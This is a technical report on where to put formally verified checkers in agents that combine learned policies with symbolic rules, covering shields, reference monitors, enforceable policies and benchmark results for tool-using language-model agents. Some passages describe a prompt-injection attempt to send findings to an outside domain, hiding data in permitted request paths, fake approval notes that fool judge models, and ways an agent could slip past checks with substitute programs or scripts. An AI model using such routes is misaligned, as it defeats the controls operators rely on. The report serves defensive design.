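# Where to put the verifiable boundary in an agent that is part learned and part symbolic

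## What a hybrid agent is and what a guarantee about it says

A hybrid agent is a computer program that chooses its actions partly through a trained component and partly through rules that people can read and check. The trained component might be a neural network that steers a robot arm or a language model that writes commands for a computer. The rules might be a planner, a list of permitted commands, or a few lines of code that compare each movement with a limit. Researchers classify such designs as neurosymbolic AI. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses that term broadly enough that the symbolic component can be any computer program.

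The usual argument for combining learned and symbolic parts is that each has strengths the other lacks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, argue that language models adapt well to new tasks but have no formal guarantee of correctness. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving facts about programs, are rigorous but scale poorly and take a long time to learn.

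In this report, the *learned policy* is the trained component that chooses actions or writes plans. The *symbolic layer* is the part made of explicit rules, logic or search. It contains a *checker*, a program that accepts, rejects or replaces what the learned policy proposes. The *boundary* is the point in the agent where learned output must pass the checker before it can have an effect.

### The loop of state and action

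An agent works in a loop. The policy picks an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state, and the policy picks again. In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026) experimented with a simulated robot arm that receives 25 numbers describing its situation at each step. Its action is a velocity for the hand plus a decision about whether to grasp, and its task is to pick up a cube and hold it at a marked point.

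The standard mathematical form of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines it as $(S, s_0, \mathrm{Act}, \mathcal{P})$, where $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ is the starting state, $\mathrm{Act}$ is the set of actions, and $\mathcal{P}(s, a, s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The process is called "Markov" because that probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ takes the path so far, $s_0 a_1 s_1 \ldots s_t$, and returns a probability for each action available in $s_t$. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trace*.

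For a language-model agent, the state includes files, accounts and web pages, and an action is a tool call, a request to run a command or send a message. Nobody can write down $\mathcal{P}$ for all of that. Proofs therefore either use an *environment model*, a simplified description of how the world responds, or constrain only the actions without modeling the response.

A checker adds one step to the loop. Heck and colleagues define a shield, their name for a checker on actions, as a function that takes the history and the policy's choice and returns either that choice or a different one. The definition doesn't include the policy itself, so an engineer can build the checker without knowing which policy it will check, and can swap in a newer policy later without redoing the proof.

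The checker applies a *rule*, a requirement precise enough for a program to decide whether a trace met it. Rules refer to the world through *predicates*, yes-or-no facts about the current state. In the robot-arm task the rule for grasping is

$$\text{fingers open} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{holding} \;\wedge\; \text{reached}$$

so the hand may close only if its fingers are open, it holds nothing yet, and it has reached the block. Each predicate is a small calculation. "The gripper is at the block", for instance, compares the horizontal distance between the two with a threshold and also requires the gripper to be the higher of the two.

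### Four places for the rule

The placements differ in what the checker examines and when.

| Placement | What the checker examines | When | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | A subgoal or a whole plan | Before the policy acts on it | Reject the plan or choose another subgoal |
| Below | Each proposed action | Between proposal and effect | Block or replace the action |
| Beside | The state of the running system | In parallel with the policy | Hand control to a simple verified controller |
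| Inside | The policy's behaviour in training, or the network's output | During training, or as the network computes | Penalise the behaviour, or give the output zero probability |

A checker placed above the policy checks only what the agent plans to do. In one design that Oswald and colleagues describe, a planner orders subgoals based on what each action requires and causes, and a separate learned policy handles each subgoal. Even when the plan is correct, a robot arm can still drop a block while carrying it out.

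When the checker sits below the policy, every action must pass through it before reaching the world. If the checker instead sits beside the policy, actions go straight to the world by default, and the checker intervenes only when the agent nears a limit. A proof for this second arrangement has to show that the fallback controller will always have enough time and room to recover.

The inside placement covers two methods of very different strength: a designer can penalise violations during training, or build the network so that forbidden outputs get probability zero. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it, because penalties let the network accept a violation in return for some other gain and guarantee nothing about future inputs.

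Oswald and colleagues tested one set of rules in three arrangements, which cover two of these positions, and they know of no earlier comparison like it. Their "verifier" sits below the policy and works only after training. Their "enforcer" sits in the same place but is already active while the policy learns. Their "learner" trains the rules into the network and removes the external check. The verifier can execute actions as well as veto them. If the policy proposes no grasp and exactly one grasp is legal, the verifier executes it, so a mistake in the rules could make the arm do something that the policy never proposed.

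### Safety and liveness

What a checker can enforce depends on the kind of requirement. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a requirement as the set of traces that meet it and distinguish two basic kinds of requirement.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, for example that the gripper never closes while it already holds a block. A trace that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if, for every trace $\sigma$ outside $P$, there is some $i$ such that every trace beginning with the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ is also outside $P$.

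A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. No finite part of a run can rule this out, because the answer may still come. Formally, every finite trace can be extended to a trace in $P$.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "bring the cube to the mark without dropping it" combines never dropping the cube (safety) with eventually reaching the mark (liveness). A checker that can only veto actions can help prevent drops, but it cannot make the agent reach the mark. For many agents, it could ensure safety by blocking everything, so *permissiveness*, the amount of safe behaviour a checker lets through unchanged, matters as much as the proof. In other cases, such as a car at speed, doing nothing can be unsafe, so the checker needs a safe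 action to substitute for the one it blocks.

### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees about hybrid agents share one form. For every policy $\pi$, if the assumptions $A$ hold, then every trace $\tau$ that $\pi$ produces behind the checker satisfies the rule $\varphi$:

$$\forall \pi:\quad A \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \tau \in \mathrm{Traces}(\pi, \text{checker}):\ \tau \models \varphi$$

This is a *policy-independent guarantee*. Heck and colleagues call their version strong safety, meaning that the shield makes every policy safe within the assumed model.

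*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a language-model agent that a security firm hires out to probe a client's websites for weaknesses. The client permits up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD (the types that fetch information), with reports going to a single dashboard. A checker tests each proposed effect against five conditions: the target is in scope, the contract allows the effect, the contract does not forbid it, the budget has room, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved place.

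In their example run, the agent fetches a page on api.example.com, which the checker allows. Another page redirects it to admin.example-corp.com, and the checker denies the follow-up request because that host is out of scope. Later, a hostile page contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to evil.com. The agent tries to follow it, and the checker denies that attempt too, regardless of the agent's reason for making it.

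The proof is by induction over the run. An empty trace satisfies the contract. Suppose the trace so far satisfies it and the agent proposes another effect. If the checker denies the effect, the trace doesn't change. If the checker allows it, the effect has met all five conditions, so the longer trace also satisfies the contract. The argument assumes nothing about the agent, so the theorem holds even if an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent deliberately tries to break the contract. David and colleagues verified the core of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

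The argument can be this short and still prove a strong result because it assumes most of what the result depends on. Every real effect must show up as a correct event. Every event must reach the checker before it happens, and denied events must not happen. The declared disclosures must include every disclosure that the operator wants to control. David and colleagues list these as obligations on whoever deploys the system, and Lean does not check them. The obligations also limit where the boundary can go. A check in the operating system's kernel can read a connection's destination but not whether an encrypted request is a GET, so the rule "GET and HEAD only" must be checked before the request is encrypted.

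Guarantees about physical agents rest on more assumptions. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantee depends on perception and on the environment, and that it is useful only if the symbols mean what the user thinks they mean. In their example, a driving system that must stop for both red lights and pedestrians can learn to register pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decisions. But if engineers reuse the learned symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the rule about stopping for pedestrians no longer protects them.

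### Why a low failure rate is a different kind of evidence

A measured success rate describes one policy on one set of tasks. Oswald and colleagues also tested their placements in a maze where the agent must open a box, take out a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a ball. The plain learned policy succeeded in 88.8% of runs, the verifier version in 90.0%, the learner in 93.8% and the enforcer in 98.2%. A designer might prefer the learner to the verifier based on these figures, but both averages have spreads of 7 to 8 points, so the order could be due to chance. Only the verifier and the enforcer guarantee that the agent never picks up, drops or toggles anything unless the preconditions hold. This guarantee does not cover finishing the maze, which the enforcer failed to do in 1.8% of runs.

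Rates that count violations directly have a limit too. If 3,000 runs pass without one, a statistician can put the true rate below about one in a thousand with 95% confidence, for that policy and for tasks drawn in the same way. The figure does not carry over to a policy that looks for gaps. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, made the same point about the "tiger teams" that broke into computers to test them. When such a team fails, all one can conclude is that the security of the system is unknown. (No known team had failed yet.)

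Measurement has one advantage over proof, because trials on the real machine include the effects of sensor faults and modelling errors that a proof assumes away. An assessor therefore needs trials to find out whether the proof's assumptions hold in ordinary use.

### Conditions on the checker itself

Anderson's problem in 1972 was close to the present one. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and some of them might write programs to get at files they had no right to read. The defence could not depend on the good behaviour of those programs. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do, and set three conditions for it:

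- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check has escaped it.
- It must always be invoked. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

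Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell machine whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would. But each program called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

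In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second condition its fullest form under the name *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The requirement also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also explain that gaps in a checker survive so long because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access, so nobody notices them.

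NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's catalogue, still contains a reference-monitor control with Anderson's three conditions almost word for word. The agency last amended the catalogue in August 2025. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the control is in none of the catalogue's baselines, the default sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

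Many language-model agents fail the conditions because their rules sit in the prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control, and the text can override the rule, however carefully worded. The check must therefore be outside the model, but it must also cover every path. If the checker is itself a language model, it reads text that the agent controls.

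*Agenra* (2026) describes a design closer to Anderson's. Before a tool runs, a small core with properties proved in Lean compares the call with the state of the task and uses up any approval the call depends on. This removes one kind of remembered check, because a later call cannot reuse that approval. The paper lists its remaining assumptions, which include the correctness of the Python code that carries calls to the core and the behaviour of the external tools. The core confirms that a reviewer's approval exists, but the proof does not cover whether the reviewer judged well.

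All of these assumptions are on the left of the arrow in the formula, and an implication is trivially true whenever its left side is false. Some of the assumptions don't depend on the policy behind the checker. For example, a correct proof about the checker's code stays correct when the policy improves. Others do depend on what the policy does, and for those $A$ should be written $A(\pi)$. A robot arm can move a block to a spot where the camera's reading of it is wrong, and a software agent can come across a tool whose effects produce no event. Even when no events are missing, each event leaves out some details. In the contract of David and colleagues, a web request is recorded as a host, a port, a protocol, a method and a size, without the path. An agent could write its findings into the path of a permitted GET request to a client server that an attacker already controls. The trace would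 satisfy the contract, and the attacker would have the findings. A weak policy would seldom find any of these gaps by chance. For a stronger one, the choice of where to put the boundary depends only on which assumptions the policy can make false by its own choices.

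## Deciding which requirements a program can check

A designer usually starts from requirements in ordinary prose, such as an airline's handbook for its service staff. Before choosing where to put the boundary, the designer has to find out which requirements a program could enforce. A program cannot enforce some of them because their logical form prevents a checker from telling, at any point in a run, that the agent has broken them. It cannot enforce many more because they depend on a fact that no program can reliably decide.

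### Stopping the run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limit on what a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are examples of such monitors. A monitor of this kind has access only to the current run, so it can enforce only requirements that each run meets or fails on its own.

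The monitor also can't check future steps. If the trace so far breaks the requirement, the monitor must stop the program even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before taking them. An enforceable requirement must therefore be one that later steps can't satisfy once it has been broken. The monitor must also reject a bad trace after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet both conditions, so a monitor that can only stop a run can't enforce any other kind of requirement.

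Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it with two states, starting in "no file read" and moving to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send ends the run. Under another rule, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. The monitor can enforce this too, but the seller can still stop working and keep the money. No monitor of this kind can guarantee that every customer who pays gets the service, because that is not a safety property.

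A deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" becomes "nobody waits more than 60 seconds", and a violation then occurs at an identifiable moment in a trace. The monitor cannot enforce this deadline by halting the program, because time keeps passing. It can enforce a limit of 1,000 program steps, because halting the program stops the step count.

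Secrecy is harder to check because whether a secret has influenced a message depends on what the message would have been in other runs with a different secret, and a monitor observes only one run. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. Schneider shows that this is sound, since enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original. However, the stricter rule also stops some harmless runs.

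### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines what a monitor gains if it can also suppress the program's actions and insert its own. The monitor must be sound, meaning that whatever reaches the outside world meets the requirement, and transparent, meaning that it does not change runs that already meet the requirement.

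An editing monitor can hold back a program's actions while reporting them to the program as done, then release the whole sequence once it is valid. This lets it enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor can enforce this requirement without causing the audit itself, by holding back every action until the audit action arrives. If the program never audits, none of its actions take effect, and the resulting empty trace counts as valid.

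A monitor still cannot enforce some other liveness properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It can always open the next file before closing the previous one, so the sequence of actions may never reach a point where every file is closed and the monitor could release the sequence.

Holding actions back also fails when the program needs a real response. A monitor cannot fake sending an email, because the reply comes only if the email goes out. Many tool calls of a language-model agent are like this, so *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a gate that must decide on each call before it takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards. The gate enforces exactly the safety properties whose permitted histories it can recognise with its own memory. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a payment cannot be retracted once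 it goes out, and blocking it would spoil a run in which the confirmation was about to come. If the confirmation can come first, "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property and the gate can enforce it. A checker that receives a whole plan in advance can also look for the confirmation later in the plan.

An engineer with many rules will want software that finds the ones that can never block anything. Ray also warns that no algorithm can do this in general if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. An algorithm exists for a more restricted language, in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a constant. That language can still express a spending cap for each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

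### Facts the checker must decide

A safety property is enforceable only if the checker can evaluate every predicate in it. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can use the recipient, amount, date and payments so far to decide whether a transfer would exceed the daily cap. It cannot decide in the same way whether an email contains personal data, so the checker has to rely on a fallible judge, such as a language model.

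Which requirements a checker can decide also depends on the information it receives. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorted the 43 requirements in the airline handbook of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language-model agent serves simulated customers, by the information needed to check them. A checker can decide only 14 from the contents of the tool call, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. Another 10 need only a database lookup, such as the rule that basic-economy customers cannot change flights. Of the rest, 15 need the conversation, for example to confirm that the customer has said yes to the summary, and 4 need both the conversation and the database. A checker with read access to the database could therefore decide 24 of the 43.

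Cleverer code cannot make up for the missing conversation. A booking call that follows an explicit yes can be identical to one that doesn't, so a checker that receives only the call must get one of the two wrong. If $p(H,A)$ is the probability that call $A$ complies with the handbook after history $H$, then leaving out $H$ adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big]$$

to the squared error of the best possible prediction. The added error is zero only if the history makes no difference to whether a given call complies.

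### How many requirements pass

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of tool-using language-model agents. In 49, the agent gets no safety requirement. One of these, AgentHarm, fails an agent that helps forge a passport, but the agent's instructions contain nothing about putting safety before the user's wishes. Another 19 state only goals with undefined terms, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". These two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Five give too little information to classify, and seven state requirements that an assessor could verify from the agent's actions.

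Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than a company's needs. But missing rules are also hard to reconstruct later. The team tried to recover them from the test data and found contradictions. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for customer-management software, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, a question about whether a sales lead qualifies. Another requires it to answer nearly the same question, so no single rule fits both.

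The second part of the study covers three benchmarks: the airline part of τ²-bench, an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and an assistant for electronic medical records (MedAgentBench). It assesses whether any of six kinds of check could enforce each requirement. The examples in the table are for an airline agent.

| Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation (a test on a tool call before it runs) | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the user who asks |
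| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user |
| Temporal logic | Block every other tool until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have fixed code, instead of the model, ask the user to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation instead of one that the model writes |

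The team set aside sentences that only give information or that no behaviour of the agent could satisfy. The checks could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline benchmark, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical figure deserves less weight because that benchmark had no safety rules of its own, so the team had language models write them. On the other two benchmarks the share is 86%. Nearly all of the checks are simple. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements, all of them medical, need temporal logic or information flow, and API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable airline requirements.

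The airline share is far above the 14 of 43 that Kang and colleagues found decidable from the call alone. The teams divided the handbook differently, but most of the gap probably arises because Hong and colleagues let the checks read the database and let fixed code ask for confirmation. Code that asks the question can require a fixed reply, so it doesn't have to interpret the chat to determine whether the customer agreed.

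Four kinds of requirement resisted:

- **Style and persona.** A medical assistant must stay neutral and offer no medical judgement.
- **No invented facts.** The airline agent may give only information that came from the user or a tool.
- **Procedure.** The agent must ask for the customer's details before it asks about the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.

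An agent breaks each of these requirements at an identifiable step, such as the message that contains the invented fact. They are therefore safety properties, and Schneider's reason does not rule them out. They are hard to check because no program can reliably recognise that step in free text.

A language model can judge such cases, but its error rate can only be measured, and its answers are not guaranteed to be right. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models conversations and written rules, and asked which rules each conversation had violated. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the rules also used an invented vocabulary. Stronger models have appeared since, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers.

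Judges with a narrower job do better. Kang and colleagues had a model judge read the conversation before every call that changes data. With this judge, agents built on three models refused in all four trials of all 24 airline tasks that called for refusal. When the simulated customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, the GPT 5.4 agent refused in all four trials on only 21 of the 24 tasks. Ray found that a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A judge's error rate therefore depends on text that an attacker, or the agent itself, may be able to write.

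### Rewriting a requirement so that a program can check it

A requirement that a program can't check can sometimes be replaced by a similar one that it can. Let $R$ be the set of traces that the original requirement allows and $R'$ the set that the replacement allows. If $R' \subseteq R$, the replacement is stronger, so enforcing it also enforces the original, but it may block some acceptable behaviour. If $R \subseteq R'$, the replacement is weaker, so it blocks nothing that the original allows, but it may miss some violations.

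The handbook includes the rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". To check it, a program would have to decide what counts as an offer and what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation", which takes one string comparison. But this rule covers only the tools, so the agent can still promise a voucher in the chat. The agent can also tell the user which word to type. Hong and colleagues call this version weaker, but it is also stricter in one respect, because it blocks the payment when a user asks by writing "I want my money back". Each version therefore allows some traces that the other forbids.

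A form that is stronger throughout has to cover the offer as well as the payment. For example, the designer could restrict the agent to fixed messages and let it send those that mention compensation only after the customer has pressed a button to request it. The agent could then never offer compensation unasked, but it would also lose free conversation, which was probably the reason for using a language model. Customers who asked for compensation in their own words would make no progress until they found the button.

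The choice depends on how much harm an improper promise would do. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled, so the gap in the weaker form is a real risk for an airline. They also give a stronger form of the procedure requirement, which splits booking into stages, each with its own sub-agent. A program could then enforce the order of the questions, but the developers would have to rebuild the agent.

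A designer should record how each rewritten rule differs from the original. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns the checkable parts of three customer-service handbooks into 45 rules over 43 tools. Two of the rules are stricter than the original text, so the experiments separately count the calls those two block. Without a separate count, a reader could think a blocked call violated the handbook when it did not.

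### What the checks did to violations and task success

In the third part of their study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without enforcing the checks. All agents had the full set of rules in their prompts. Without enforcement, the checks recorded violations but let the calls through.

| Agent and tasks | Runs in violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
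|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, airline | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, car assistant | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| GPT-5, medical records, users who try to cause violations | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The 20% for GPT-5 on airline tasks could be an underestimate, because the team could not classify another 10% of those runs.

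With the checks on, the share of runs in violation is zero in every row, because the experiment defines a violation as a call that the checks would reject, and the checks stop such calls from taking effect. The figure covers only the rules that the team turned into checks, which leaves out 9 of the 51 airline requirements. For medical records, the team added checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, since most of the others needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for particular medicines. A badly written check would not raise the figure either, because the same code defines what a violation is. CAR-bench's own compliance score, which relies partly on a language-model judge, rose from 83% to 97%, so some violations remained by this measure.

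Task success rose wherever the team measured it. The airline differences could easily be chance (p = 0.18 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for GPT-5), but the other two are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues read the runs and suggest that the error message shows the agent why its call failed, so it can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

An independent test on the airline tasks points to the same conclusion. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four small checks, and the success rate with GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost identical when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a result they did not replicate. They also audited the individual checks. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the baggage check's 42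 blocks were wrong. On one task, the agent kept hitting the same block and never finished.

Imprecise checks can do more harm than good. Kang and colleagues tested guards that decide from the tool call without reading the conversation. The share of airline tasks that the agent solved in all four trials fell from 72% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 46% to 52% with GPT 5.4. They attribute the losses to the guards blocking legitimate changes. The evidence supports adding precise checks. A designer can find imprecise ones by auditing what each check blocks in ordinary work, though this audit will miss any rule that lets through something its author meant to forbid.

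An assessor should also ask what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues' checks let the call through. This avoids false blocks, but the guarantee then holds only if the check never crashes.

### Why open-ended agents are harder

Hong and colleagues found verifiable rules for the agent as a whole in 5 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents and in none of the 55 for general-purpose agents. Specialised agents have a fixed job, which doesn't guarantee such rules but does limit what a designer has to consider. The airline agent in the experiment has 16 tools, so a designer can go through them one at a time and ask what each could do wrong, whereas an agent with a command line can do anything a command can do.

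*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected the instruction files for coding agents from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or restrict an action. Of these, 83% concern something that software can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. Only 26.4% of the observable statements are complete as written, such as "Never push to main directly". Another 64.2% depend on the project. For example, to enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", a checker needs the command that runs the tests. The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task, for example on whether the user has approved an update.

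Zheng and colleagues let the agent fill in these details because it has already read the project. The resulting rules help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes, but they cannot restrain an uncooperative one, which could name a command that tests nothing. In their design, only rules loaded before the agent starts carry a guarantee, and the agent cannot change those.

An agent's actions are also harder to observe. A check on tool calls misses a commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier. Zheng and colleagues therefore check in the operating system's kernel, which also covers the programs that a script starts. Even there, a rule that matches the program "git" misses a substitute the agent wrote, although the substitute's network connections remain visible.

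Which requirements a program can check depends largely on the tools the designer gives the agent. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading any file that the agent has copied from a confidential list and not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the checker can track the copies directly. If it has only a general command line, each event is a string of text, and the rule only approximates what its author wanted.

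Narrower tools may reduce violations even without checks. In the medical benchmark, Hong and colleagues replaced two general tools for web requests with eight specific ones, and the share of runs with violations fell from 39% to 23%. Task success also fell, from 64% to 59%, but rose to 67% once the eight tools had checks.

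## Checking each action before it takes effect

The checks that Hong and colleagues tested mostly decide whether a single tool call may go ahead. That is enough when the call itself is the violation, but other actions break no rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. A checker of single actions, called an *action filter* or shield, must therefore also block actions that lead to a state with no safe way out.

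### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a controller for the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. The valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open and nothing when closed, while between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also hold each new setting for at least three seconds. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so a policy trained to save energy operates the valve.

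The shield exists before the agent runs. Building it takes five steps:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. Each second, the automaton reads the water level and the valve action and moves to its next state. For the tank, the state records the valve's setting and how long the valve has held it. An early switch or a level outside the limits leads to an error state.
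2. Write the environment model as a second automaton that reads the same inputs. While the valve is open, the level may rise by 0 to 2 litres in a second. While it is closed, the level may fall by 0 to 1. Any other change leads to the model's own error state. The model must accept everything the real tank can do, and it may accept more.
3. Combine the two automata into a game whose states are pairs, one state from each. Every second, a player who stands for the environment picks the next level, and a player who stands for the agent picks the valve action. The agent's player wins if the rule is never broken. The tank's game has 602 states.
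4. Find the *winning region* $W$, the set of states from which the agent's player can win whatever the other player does.
5. In every state, permit exactly the actions that stay inside $W$.

Let $F$ be the safe states of the game, and let $\delta(g, l, a)$ be the state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. The fourth step starts with all the safe states and removes those that the agent's player cannot hold, until nothing changes:

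$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \forall l\ \exists a\ \ \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}$$

The shield then permits the actions

$$\{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

While the agent runs, the shield only has to keep track of the current state of the game and look up this set.

### Why the limits are 93 and 4 litres

With levels in whole litres, 99 is the highest safe reading and 1 is the lowest. Suppose the valve is open and has to stay open for one more second. The level can rise by 2 litres in that time, so a tank at 98 litres is already lost, although it has not overflowed. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, the highest safe level is 95. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds, so for a level $x$

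$$x + 3 \times 2 \le 99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \le 93$$

and the shield bars opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can flow out:

$$x - 3 \times 1 \ge 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \ge 4$$

The shield therefore blocks closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres. These limits apply to switching the valve, and one that has already been open for three seconds may stay open at up to 97 litres. The permitted actions therefore depend on the valve's history as well as the level.

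The agent also needs a safe action at the end of the three seconds. At 99 litres it can close the valve, and the level then cannot rise. At 1 litre it can open the valve, and the smallest inflow then matches the largest outflow. If the outflow could reach 1.5 litres a second, the tank might drain even with the valve always open. The winning region would be empty, so the engineer would learn before installing anything that no controller can meet the requirement.

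### Offering safe actions or correcting the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in two positions. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses. The policy can choose any action on the list, but it must handle a list that changes from step to step.

A *post-posed* shield acts after the policy has chosen an action. It lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one with a safe action fixed in advance. This works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield. However, the replacement does not depend on what the original action was meant to achieve. A car barred from turning left might turn sharply right when slowing down would have been better. The policy can reduce this problem by ranking several actions. The shield then takes the first safe one and uses its own replacement only if every ranked action is unsafe.

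Both versions allow the same actions, and the proofs below apply to both. The shield usually has to stay in place after training, because a policy trained with it may still propose unsafe actions.

### The two proofs

The proof of correctness is by induction. Suppose the game starts in $W$ and is still in $W$ after some number of steps. By the definition of $W$, at least one action leads to another state in $W$ whatever the next reading is, so there is always an action the shield can permit. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also in $W$. As long as the tank behaves as the model allows, no state in $W$ breaks the rule, so the trace never breaks it. The guarantee is policy-independent because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses among the permitted actions.

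The second proof shows that the shield blocks no more than it has to. Suppose it blocks an action $a$. Then $a$ leads out of $W$, and from there the environment's player can force a violation in finitely many steps, using only behaviour that the model accepts. Imagine a second tank in which every change of level that the model accepts has some positive probability. This tank fits the model and everything observed so far, but taking $a$ in it leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does later. A shield that must be safe for every environment that fits the model therefore has to block $a$.

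The shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, because the level reaches 98.5 litres at most. A shield built on a bound of 2 litres a second still blocks it. A tighter bound would let the shield allow more actions, but the engineer would have to be sure that the bound always holds.

### When the world departs from the model

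A worn valve might let in 3 litres in one second, which the model rules out. The model's automaton then goes to its error state, and Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the agent's player from that point. Without this convention, the environment's player could win from any state by adding 50 litres at once, and no shield would exist.

Under this convention, the shield stops protecting the agent once the model enters its error state. After that, every action keeps the game in a winning state, so the shield permits all of them for the rest of the run, including opening the valve at 98 litres. Entering the error state means the model is wrong, so an engineer could use it to trigger an alarm that hands control to a simpler controller.

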